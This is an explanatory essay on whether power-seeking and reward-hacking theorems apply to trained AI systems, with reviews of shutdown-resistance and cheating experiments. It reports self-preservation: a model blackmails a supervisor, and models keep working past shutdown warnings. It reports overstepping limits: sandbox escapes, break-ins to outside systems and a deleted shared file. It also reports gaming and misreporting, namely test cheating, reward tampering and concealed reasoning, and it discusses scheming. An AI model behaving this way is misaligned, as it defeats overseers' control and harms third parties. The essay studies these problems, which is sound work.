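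It is debatable whether simplicity alone explains this result. A commenter on that account understood why a policy of being evil everywhere would be simpler, but was surprised that it would also do better on the medical data. One suggested explanation is that a narrowly harmful model has to recognise medical questions and incurs a large loss whenever it fails to, while a model that is harmful everywhere never makes that error. If so, the general solution is learned partly because it fits the data better in practice.

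#### How well can anyone predict the choice?

Experts surveyed before the emergent misalignment results came out failed to predict them. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, had more success using measurements of the models themselves. They recorded the models' internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training, and could use it to predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule to push training towards a different solution, but found no strong run that was better aligned overall at a similar or lower training loss, so the bias towards the general solution didn't depend on one particular schedule.

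Small details of the data can still change the result. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but that most of this effect came from differences in answer length. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the content, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

Later stages of training can also erase a bias that earlier ones created. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it less aligned in situations resembling those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. Whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI made little difference on more realistic chat and agent tests.

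## Do the power-seeking results hold for policies that are not optimal?

A trained network can earn nearly the maximum reward and still behave unlike the optimal policy, so theorems about optimal policies don't automatically apply to it. Turner and Tadepalli found that many other ways of making decisions also favour survival under most permutations of an agent's utilities, including some that are as far from optimal as possible.

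### What replaces optimality

Their framework starts from a decision procedure, which takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and gives the probability of each outcome. Let A be a small set of outcomes, such as Pac-Man dying, and B a larger one, such as Pac-Man eating the cherry and eating the apple. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation of the parameter that makes B more likely than A whenever A was more likely before.

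Turner and Tadepalli prove that if a procedure can be retargeted from A to B in n ways, then in any orbit, the set of all permutations of one parameter, at least n times as many members favour B as favour A. This requires n permutations that each turn every member favouring A into one that favours B. The procedure must be able to accept the resulting parameters, and no two of the permutations may ever produce the same one.

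The proof is by counting. Suppose k members favour A. Each of the n permutations turns them into k members that favour B, because a permutation never turns two different members into the same one. No two of the permutations produce the same member, so together they produce nk. In Pac-Man, swapping death's utility with the cherry's or with the apple's gives n = 2, which explains the four-to-two split among the permutations.

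### Good, bad and random choosers

The proof does not depend on how good the agent's decisions are. The table shows six ways of choosing among the three Pac-Man outcomes. The utilities are 10, 5 and 0, except in the last row, where they are 10, 9.9 and 0.

| How the agent chooses | Permutations where death is likelier | Where survival is likelier | Where they are equal | Average chance of death |
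|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best outcome | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| The worst outcome | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Any outcome, at random | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| At random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1/3 |
| Always death | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Death if it is within 0.1 of the best, otherwise the best | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |

The first four agents are retargetable from death to survival and the last two are not. Turner and Tadepalli prove that any agent whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options will show the tendency if the larger set of options contains copies of the smaller one. An agent therefore doesn't have to be close to optimal to show the tendency, since even one that deliberately picks the worst outcome does. Being close to optimal isn't sufficient either, because the agent in the last row is nearly optimal but doesn't show the tendency, as its small errors all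 favour death.

The theorem about seeking power covers so many kinds of agent because it depends only on the number of outcomes on each side. The random chooser survives two times in three because two of the three outcomes involve survival. The same is true on average of every agent that pays no attention to which outcome is which. Permuting the utilities lets death, cherry and apple trade places, so each has an average probability of 1/3 over the whole orbit. The theorem therefore can't distinguish an agent that stays alive in order to get something from one that has no aims. It also has the problem that Thorstad raised with Dreamland, where adding harmless states changes the count.

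The definition also covers some policies that cannot be retargeted. A Pac-Man that always eats the cherry counts as retargetable, even though changing the utilities cannot redirect it. This is because the definition restricts only the parameters that favour death, and this policy has no such parameters.

Skill still matters. Picking a random outcome is very different from pressing random buttons, just as driving to a random destination is different from turning the steering wheel at random, a comparison Turner and Tadepalli make. A Pac-Man player that pressed random buttons would soon run into a ghost. The random chooser in the table must play well enough to reach the apple whenever it picks the apple.

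### Training as the thing to be retargeted

For a trained network, the training process must be retargetable. It takes a reward function as its parameter and produces a policy, which then brings about some outcome. Turner and Tadepalli work through an example in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and rarely receives a reward.

They first distinguish choosing between actions from choosing between outcomes. Only the second produces a tendency towards survival. Suppose the player will die at the start unless they climb down a ladder. If an agent values its five possible first actions for their own sake, it will usually die, because four of them are fatal. But an agent that values where it ends up will usually climb down, because nearly all the possible endings lie beyond the ladder.

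Suppose an agent always ends up, after 1,000 steps, at whichever screen has the highest reward. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, since the player can be in different rooms with different scores and possessions. If there are 50 times as many, then at least 50 times as many permutations of the reward make the agent leave the room as make it stay.

No practical training algorithm finds the best of all those screens, so Turner and Tadepalli consider a simpler reward, which gives a fixed number of points for each key, sword, torch or amulet the player holds at the end. DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room under any such reward, so swapping item values cannot make it leave. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms and find a sword. If it trains a policy that stays in the first room with the key, the key must be worth more than the sword.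 Swapping the two values then produces a policy that leaves to fetch the sword.

They speculate that better training algorithms are generally more retargetable, because developers want algorithms that work for many different tasks. On this view, the reinforcement-learning agents of 2022 couldn't learn behaviour as complicated as resisting being switched off, but more capable agents would begin to resist. Instead of optimality, the argument requires only that training can find the outcomes that need power and can be steered towards them, which is a weaker and more realistic condition.

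The argument is less secure when extended from the game to the real world. A developer might well swap the values of a key and a sword, but most permutations of a reward over states of the world are rewards that nobody would choose. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove that people will build power-seeking AI, and that the results give no cause for concern if the system is aligned or its decisions aren't retargetable.

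A KL penalty can make a language model hard to retarget even if training reaches the optimum. Suppose the base model resists shutdown with a probability of one in a million, and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1. If resisting earns a reward of 1 and complying earns 0, the optimal policy resists only about 2 per cent of the time. If the rewards are swapped, it resists even less often, so it usually complies in both cases. If β is 0.04 instead, swapping the rewards does change which action the optimal policy usually takes.

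### Counting only the goals that fit the training data

A count over all possible rewards ignores that training is supposed to narrow down what an agent will pursue. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) count only the goals consistent with training. They assume that the agent learns a goal and represent it as a reward function, which may differ from the one used in training. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's actions are optimal in all the states it visited in training. For an agent trained on CoinRun levels with the coin at the far end, the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

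The agent then arrives in a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others lead elsewhere. It has never visited any of the states it can reach from there. It receives the shutdown state's reward once. Some of the other states are recurrent, meaning the agent can be certain of returning to them, so it can collect their rewards repeatedly.

Suppose that shutdown gives a reward of 8 and staying in a certain room gives 0.5 per step. With γ at 0.9, staying there forever is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes the room worth 80 and shutdown 0.5, so the agent stays on. Whenever shutdown is optimal, the same swap makes staying on better if the room's discounted number of visits (10 in the example) is greater than 1. This is because shutdown must have had the larger reward to be optimal, and after the swap the room gives that reward more than once,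 even after discounting.

Each such room gives a different swap, so the theorem on retargetability applies. If there are n such rooms, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. That is 50 per cent for one room, 90 per cent for nine and 99 per cent for ninety-nine. More rooms qualify as γ approaches 1. If training picks the agent's goal at random from the compatible set, the probability that the agent will avoid shutdown is also at least n/(n + 1).

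Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, which training draws at random from the compatible set. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that rewards are never negative, that γ is high, and that the agent can't get from the new state back to any state it knew in training. Some of these assumptions affect the result more than they may appear to. Suppose, for example, that rewards could be negative, with shutdown giving −0.5 once and the room giving −1 per step. The agent would shut down, and it would still do so if the two rewards were swapped, because repeated rewards of −0.5 would add up to less than −1.

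The proof also requires the agent to act optimally for its learned goal in a situation it has never met. The argument therefore still assumes optimality, but for a different reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly criticises the theorem for replacing one idealisation, optimality, with another, compatibility with training.

#### Where the conclusion comes from

Rewards in unvisited states have no effect on training, so whatever the agent learned, the compatible set contains every possible assignment of rewards to those states. The choice about shutdown depends only on those rewards, so the restriction to compatible goals rules out nothing relevant to it. The argument still relies on the original count, applied to the unvisited part of the environment, and on the assumption that training is equally likely to produce each of the goals counted.

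Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes that assumption with the example of someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. The person could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. Nobody would put the chance of walking away at one in four, because the person has learned about theft and cruelty from other cases. Thorstad argues that current AI systems similarly learn general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

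This is a good reason to reject the even draw, but it doesn't settle what should replace it. The CoinRun agents also carried a habit from training into new levels, that of running to the right. An agent trained always to finish its tasks might similarly keep trying to finish them when someone wants to switch it off. Thorstad accepts that including more shutdown requests in training may be worthwhile.

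The model also leaves out the operator's request. In the new state, shutdown is one of several available actions, but in practice an operator usually asks for it. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request can also be evidence that carrying on is a mistake. If the people in charge urgently want an agent to stop, and the agent wants good results, it should become less confident that carrying on will produce them. This reply works only for agents that already give some weight to what people want, and goals drawn uniformly at random would seldom produce such an agent.

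#### Turner's objection

Turner criticised the result in comments on an online version of the paper, arguing that its central assumption is already known to describe trained networks poorly. Turner's example was an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in a region at the top right. The goals compatible with this training include every possible preference about mazes with the cheese elsewhere, such as a wish to stand in the bottom left corner. If a maze has 400 reachable squares, 20 of them in the top right region, an evenly drawn favourite square would lie in that region 5 per cent of the time. The trained agent instead tended to go to the top right and sometimes went for the cheese. Turner had predicted this before seeing the results, reasoning that training would strengthen behaviour connected with whatever had accompanied the reward.

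The authors agreed that learning a compatible goal was a strong assumption that might not hold. They said they had ordinary reinforcement learning in mind, not language models. They mainly replied that one can predict that an agent will seek power without predicting its exact goal. They argued that even the motivations Turner described would probably lead to some power-seeking, because power is useful for so many things. Turner still expected goal-directed systems to converge on power-seeking, but denied that the theorem gave a valid argument for this.

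Another commenter defended the paper by arguing that the result applies to any agent that behaves as if it were maximising a reward function, even if the agent contains nothing like one. Turner answered that someone can nearly always find a reward function that fits behaviour after the fact, and that the assumption should be judged by how well it predicts behaviour in advance.

A prediction about power could indeed succeed where a prediction about cheese fails. But the proof's prediction about power depends on the even draw of goals. If the network's inductive bias favours goals such as "do what the operator asks", it doesn't matter that most other goals would favour staying on. The reply therefore replaces the theorem with an informal claim that most of the goals training is likely to produce benefit from power, and that claim needs its own evidence.

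### The dispute over counting arguments

Arguments about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims during training so that it can pursue its own later, follow the same pattern. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, reviewed the reasons to expect scheming and found that much of the case rests on counting the goals that would lead an AI to score well. An AI that scores well because it wants what its developers want needs a fairly specific goal. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well in training serves them all, so there are more possible schemers. Carlsmith did not conclude directly from this count that training would probably produce a schemer, because training may favour some kinds of model over others. Carlsmith was more persuaded by a looser argument that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial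 weight unless something rules it out.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody in which a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, each with 19,999 possible answers. A function that fits the examples can give any answers to the remaining problems, and only about one such function in 10 to the power of 185 million gets even half of them right. By the same counting logic, the network should learn only the examples, but in practice trained networks do generalise to new problems.

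Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent bad solutions, so an inability to represent them does not explain why ordinary training avoids them. The researchers added a term to the objective that rewarded mistakes on held-out data, and obtained networks that were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Many of these bad networks were close, in their parameters, to the good ones that ordinary training finds, so ordinary training could have reached them but did not.

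The parody applies directly to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption. The answers to unseen addition problems, like the rewards of unvisited states, have no effect on training, and drawing them uniformly would predict random answers. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability when there is no known reason to favour one. The result depends on how the possibilities are divided up. If they are the six faces of a die, each face has a one-in-six chance, but if they are all the orientations in which the die could come to rest, balancing on a corner is treated as no less likely than lying flat, though a die almost never balances on a corner.

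#### Counting something else

Several critics accepted the point about functions but thought that functions were the wrong thing to count. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued for counting the ways of implementing each function instead. If a network has ten parameters, each either 0 or 1, it has 1,024 possible settings. Imagine that a simple rule fits the data and depends on only three of the parameters. The other seven can take any values, so 128 settings implement the rule. Another 32 functions also fit the data, but each is so complicated that only one setting implements it. The rule is then only one of the 33 functions that fit, but it accounts for 128 of the 160 settings that fit, or 80 per cent. Counting settings can therefore support the prediction that networks will generalise.

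This makes counting a valid method in principle, and it works in the toy example, where we know how many settings implement each function. But nobody knows what share of a large network's possible settings would make it scheme or avoid shutdown, so we can't do the count for the cases in dispute.

Another reply is right that good test results are much weaker evidence against scheming than against overfitting, which is a real gap in the parody. Researchers notice when a network fails to generalise because it gives wrong answers on new problems, but a schemer that understood its situation would give right answers for as long as that suited it. However, the reply assumes an AI that can already plan and deceive, and it gives no reason to think that training would lead the AI to use those abilities for a hostile goal.

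*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem of what to count with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a random line across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose the line. It is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random distance from the centre, and 1/4 if we choose a random midpoint inside the circle. Like "a random line", "a random goal" has no definite meaning until someone says how to choose it.

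A commenter on that essay objected that friendly goals would be a tiny share of almost any space of goals. The author replied that this is itself a counting argument, made across the possible spaces. Most possible sets of DNA for a creature as clever as a mouse would presumably produce one without legs, yet evolution made legs common. The author still thinks such counts provide some evidence, but that it is weaker the less the space resembles what training does.

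That seems a fairer verdict than "no evidence". If all we knew about a training process was that a thousand very different goals fit its data, we should be less confident that it had produced the one we wanted than if only two fit. But Belrose and Pope are right that facts about training can easily outweigh the number of goals that fit. For example, a few randomly placed coins largely corrected the CoinRun agents' behaviour, even though countless strange goals were still compatible with the training data. Belrose and Pope also estimate that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their argument doesn't support an estimate that low, because rebutting one reason to expect scheming doesn't show that it is very unlikely.

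### Do trained systems avoid shutdown?

Experiments can test the prediction without assuming anything about how training selects goals. The clearest results come from simple agents. Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad describes, trained networks to collect coins in small grids, where pressing a button makes the game last longer. Agents trained only to collect coins often learn to press the button, because longer games let them collect more coins and so earn more reward in training. The optimal policy predicts their behaviour well in this case.

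Cullen and colleagues used a different reward, designed to make agents indifferent to how long the game lasts. The best policy under their measures makes each possible length equally likely and collects as many coins as it can within that length. The trained networks came close to this optimum too. Thorstad objects that such an agent collects fewer coins than it could. If a short game allows one coin and a long game two, it averages 1.5 coins instead of 2, and the loss grows with the number of coins that only a long game allows. But the experiment shows that an agent can be near-optimal without trying to prolong its existence, if the objective gives it no reason to.

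Language models are harder to interpret, because outsiders rarely know what their training included. Thorstad recounts an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and was going to shut it down. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Because the researchers had supplied both the threat of shutdown and the means of blackmail, the result is better evidence that a model can behave this way than of how often it would.

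Schlatter and colleagues (2026) measured how often models resist shutdown. As Thorstad reports, they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and required them to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would start a script to shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

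Those figures are close to the 90 per cent that Krakovna and Kramar's formula gives for nine recurrent states, but they don't confirm the theorem. Nobody has counted the relevant states in the maths task, and a rate produced by an even draw over goals shouldn't depend on a sentence in the prompt. In the experiment, the rate depended mostly on the prompt. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent of runs. Grok 4 resisted in 67 per cent when the prompt explained that shutdown came before the current task, and in 2 per cent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

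The simplest explanation is that the models were trying to do their assigned task. The researchers had asked for a series of answers, and nothing in the original version indicated that shutdown mattered more. This still fits the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, since staying on helped the models finish the task. But the explanation doesn't require the models to value their own survival or to have acquired an unknown goal in training.

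Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether confusion explained the remaining resistance. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared completely when they told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, which was to keep requesting the next problem. It also disappeared when they told the models that the developers were shutting them down to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. If the models had been protecting their own existence, that explanation should have given them more reason to resist.

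Thorstad concludes that these results give little support to fears of catastrophe, because the task involved no serious harm and most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4. That conclusion is fair, but resistance was not limited to one model. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, the three most capable models each resisted about nine times in ten, and an operator who needs to stop a system may not have thought to include that instruction.

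## Do trained models exploit flaws in their reward as the optimal policy would?

Besides resistance to shutdown, the best-known prediction based on the optimal policy is that a capable system will cheat. Training raises the reward that a program computes, and designers rarely write a program that measures exactly what they want. The optimal policy for this reward exploits every flaw that increases it.

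Suppose a developer trains a model to write code and gives it 1 point if the code passes a set of tests, which the model can read. In one task in ten, the tests contain an error, so a correct program fails and only a program that prints the expected answers passes. An optimal policy cheats on all of these tasks. On the other tasks, a correct program and a cheating one both get 1 point, so an optimal policy may write either.

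A KL penalty weakens the prediction, because it can keep even the optimal policy from cheating if the base model almost never cheats. But developers often omit the penalty when a program checks the answers, so the prediction applies in full in those cases.

### Interfering with the reward itself

The program that computes the reward is part of the world, so an agent might be able to change it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that an agent maximising the program's output may have an incentive to alter the source code or overwrite the output. If developers train the program on human feedback, the agent could manipulate the feedback instead. Similarly, Olds and Milner reported in 1954 that an electrode in the pleasure centre of a rat's brain could increase reward directly. According to the paper, there is no principled reason why an advanced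 system designed to maximise reward couldn't use such exploits, since people can already see how they would work.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that the problem remains even if people give rewards exactly as they intend. The agent has to infer from its observations what the reward is for. If people send a large reward whenever they are satisfied with the state of the world, the agent may conclude that the goal is to get the reward sent. Its observations can't rule this out, because every reward it has received was also one that someone sent.

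Suppose an operator presses a button that gives the warehouse robot 1 point on each day when the shelves are tidy, which happens on 80 per cent of days. The robot could press the button itself. If points depend on the button, it would then get one every day. If they depend on tidy shelves, it would get none on days spent pressing the button. With 1,000 days left, a one-day trial loses at most about 0.8 points and could lead to a gain of 200, so it is worthwhile if the robot assigns more than a 0.4 per cent chance to points depending on the button. If the trial brings a point, the robot keeps pressing the button.

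The argument needs several assumptions:

- The agent can form hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person, so it thinks of the button.
- It plans ahead, understands the value of experiments and acts on that understanding.
- Its inductive bias doesn't rule out the button hypothesis in advance.
- The experiment is cheap.
- Its possible actions include some way of taking control of the reward.
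- It can succeed against people who try to prevent this.

Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* grants that an AI with few possible actions may have no way to take control, but internet access would give it many more. It compares beating an advanced agent to beating DeepMind's AlphaGo at Go. That comparison supports the argument less than it seems to, since people have beaten superhuman Go programs by surrounding a ring of stones.

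If all the assumptions hold, the agent will keep seeking resources after it presses a button, because it can use almost any extra resource to make its control a little more secure. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the researchers' conclusion that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food.

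A different objective can have a different optimum. Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia, in which the agent considers only the near future. If the robot cares about only a single day, taking the button is worthwhile only if it thinks the button has more than an 80 per cent chance of counting. They also discuss quantilisation, in which an agent picks at random from a set of fairly good actions instead of taking the best one, and they have concerns about both approaches.

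Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, describe a design called current-RF (reward function) optimisation. The agent predicts what would happen under each plan and scores the result with its current reward program. Suppose an agent rewarded for tidying shelves considers rewriting that program to output 1,000 points every day. An ordinary reward maximiser expects to receive those points, so it has a reason to rewrite the program. The redesigned agent has no such reason, because its current program gives no points for a future in which the shelves are untidy. Both agents can be optimal, so whether tampering is predicted depends on the objective as well as on how well the agent optimises it.

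### Turner's case against reward-seeking

Turner's essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training does not normally produce a reward optimiser. It defines a reward optimiser as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Such an agent need not represent reward explicitly.

Turner's main example is someone who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". The person becomes more inclined to seek reward only if they were also thinking about reward, for example that pizza would activate their reward circuitry, because learning then strengthens that thought too.

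The same reasoning applies to an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The AI may eventually understand what the button does, but its past decisions were about rubbish, and training doesn't reinforce actions the AI never tried, such as pressing the button itself. An AI that cares about tidying might even avoid the button, because it could foresee that pressing it would change what it cares about. Turner adds that if the training room has blue walls, the AI could think about making the walls blue just as it could think about reward, yet nobody expects training to produce an AI obsessed with blue walls.

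Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward doesn't necessarily produce agents whose main aim is reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people whose main aim is genetic fitness. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward is equally selecting for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects.

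In a note added in 2023, Turner restricts the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which don't learn a separate model of the consequences of actions. Turner also acknowledges in the essay that starting from a pretrained language model changes the situation in ways he had not yet analysed.

### Replies to the essay

Turner's red object example depends on reward and goal always coinciding in training. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target* that they rarely coincide so exactly. He argued that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to earn more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should come to favour the first approach. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, gave the example of a model trained on human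 ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like.

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered that an agent might come to like the task early on and then avoid the experiences that would change its aims. Byrnes also thought regularisation, such as a penalty on large parameters, might favour a policy that earns slightly less reward.

Both sides could be right, depending on how the model behaves when training starts. Suppose a model earns 0.90 on average when it tries to do the task and 0.92 when it thinks about the rater. If it thinks about the rater 1 per cent of the time, training's push towards doing so is 0.01 × (0.92 − 0.9002), or about 0.0002. If it already does so half the time, the push is 0.005, about 25 times as large.

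#### Agents that plan

The essay's claim does not cover model-based methods. An agent that predicts the reward of each plan and carries out the best one is designed to search for reward. Turner disputed this for AlphaZero, because its search relies on a learned estimate of who will win, which need not match the actual reward. A critic pointed out that the search converges on the true results if it runs long enough, even if the network makes errors. With a realistic search budget, however, those errors may remain, and the program then pursues reward as its network estimates it. KataGo, for example, sometimes devoted nearly all of its search to a losing move.

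#### Networks that learn to learn from reward

Model-free training can also produce a network that responds to reward after training has stopped. Suppose one of two buttons gives reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and there is a 1 per cent chance that they have just swapped. A simple network without memory learns to press the left button and keeps pressing it even if the buttons swap after training.

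A recurrent network that sees its past choices and rewards can learn a better rule. Each time the usual button fails, the odds that a swap has happened increase by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds start at 1 to 99, so they are 64 to 99 after three failures and 256 to 99 after four. The network should therefore switch after the fourth failure, without any change in its parameters. A trained network could realistically learn this, since the recurrent networks that Mikulik and colleagues trained on similar tasks came close to the exact optimum.

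This shows that model-free training can produce a policy that responds to reward. It doesn't show that the network is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because the task is only to get reward, so the network never has to choose between doing the task and getting reward. A network can also see rewards without pursuing them. The agent that Shah and colleagues trained to visit coloured spheres could see its penalties but kept following the wrong bot.

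#### Researchers who choose between methods

Another reply is that researchers try many algorithms and keep those that produce high scores, so research as a whole pushes towards reward even if a single update does not. One commentator therefore expected agents trained with Dreamer, a model-based algorithm designed to work well across many domains, to look more like reward maximisers than the maze agents in goal-misgeneralisation experiments. This selection is a good reason to expect higher scores, but researchers who choose by score can't distinguish a model that pursues reward from one that pursues completion of its tasks.

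### Is reward hacking a different phenomenon?

When language models began to cheat on coding tasks, many readers took this as evidence against the essay. Turner replied that "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. In reward optimisation, a model tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward program. In specification gaming, it finds an unintended way to produce an answer that scores well, such as writing the expected test results into its code. Turner holds that nearly all observed cases are specification gaming, and that the essay was only about reward optimisation.

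A model may print the expected answers only to make the tests pass, not to raise the number that the training program records. When a task has faulty tests, printing those answers earns reward without completing the task, while a correct program earns none. A model that reliably chooses the rewarded option in situations like this fits the essay's definition, whatever its motive. Turner's more recent test also requires the model to try to influence the reward signal itself, which excludes a model that only aims to pass the tests.

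Specification gaming also counts against the essay's advice to stop worrying about finding objectives that are safe to maximise. If models learn to exploit faulty tests without wanting reward, developers still have to worry about those tests.

Turner's claim about tampering has more support. In an Anthropic experiment, researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating, then gave it the chance to change its own reward program. It did so in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. An optimal policy would have done so every time the change increased its reward. However, the experiment tested only whether training on lesser forms of cheating would lead to tampering, not what the model would do after being rewarded for tampering. Once a model has tampered successfully during training, the updates make it more likely to do so again.

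Since 2022, Turner has come to consider reward optimisation more likely. Language models are trained on text about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously turn a model into a reward optimiser.

### How often do current models cheat?

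The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to hack into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. It counted any shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't targets and probed the evaluation software for the answer. AISI used a language model to check the records of each run for cheating, and it regards its figures as lower bounds because this monitor may miss cases.

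According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI ran each model 475 times. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 per cent. The three OpenAI models are too close to rank, because with 475 independent runs each, the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

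In one case, a mistake in the set-up had made the task impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. Impossible tasks are informative because a model can only cheat or fail at them. A model faces the same choice in training if its reward is flawed and honest work can't earn it.

Asking a model whether it cheated has limited use. Less than half the time, models described their cheating as wrong, and they often called it permitted. Many cheated with no sign of it in their written reasoning. Others considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. AISI also reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

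Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests agents on more ordinary work. Its benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. For example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The table combines rates from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

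| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

#### What the rates can show

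These rates measure what models do in tests after training. They don't measure how much reward the same behaviour would have received in training, so they can't show how close a model is to its optimal policy. Suppose two models each cheat in 1 per cent of test runs. The first model's training reward had no flaws, so cheating would not have increased its reward, and the model is close to its optimal policy. The second model's training gave more reward for cheating in a tenth of its tasks, but the model never discovered this, so it is far from its optimal policy.

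A high rate of cheating is also ambiguous, because training may have rewarded cheating or the model may be bad at recognising the limits of a task. The agent that deleted another team's file, for example, could have been careless. A low rate may come from later training against cheating, or from a model that detects it is being tested.

The rates do rule out the simplest prediction, that every highly trained model cheats whenever it can. Google DeepMind's models cheat at rates from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, so the developer's choices also matter. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability in its own tests, and thinks the details of training have a large influence.

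Anthropic reached a similar view in September 2026, after Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It found no single root cause, but the incidents involved biased reasoning, in which the models discounted evidence that the systems were real. This reasoning had become less common in its newer models, and Anthropic suspects that changes to the training environments caused the decline. Its checks before release had not revealed how serious the problem was. It has since added an impossible task like the one that caught AISI's model.

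An average cheating rate also gives little information about how far a model will go. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The benchmark counts such a break-in as one run with cheating, the same as a deleted file.

### Different motives, same reward

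A model's reason for cheating in one setting partly determines whether it will do something worse in another. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) try to work out which motives training favours. They treat a model as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning gives more influence to patterns that lead to rewarded actions. A motive is a pattern that favours actions the model believes will bring about a certain result.

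They describe three kinds of motive that can earn the maximum reward. Fitness-seekers want reward itself or something closely tied to it, such as continued influence over the model's behaviour after training. Schemers seek reward only as a means to a later aim. The third kind is a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the rater in conversation, which together earn as much reward.

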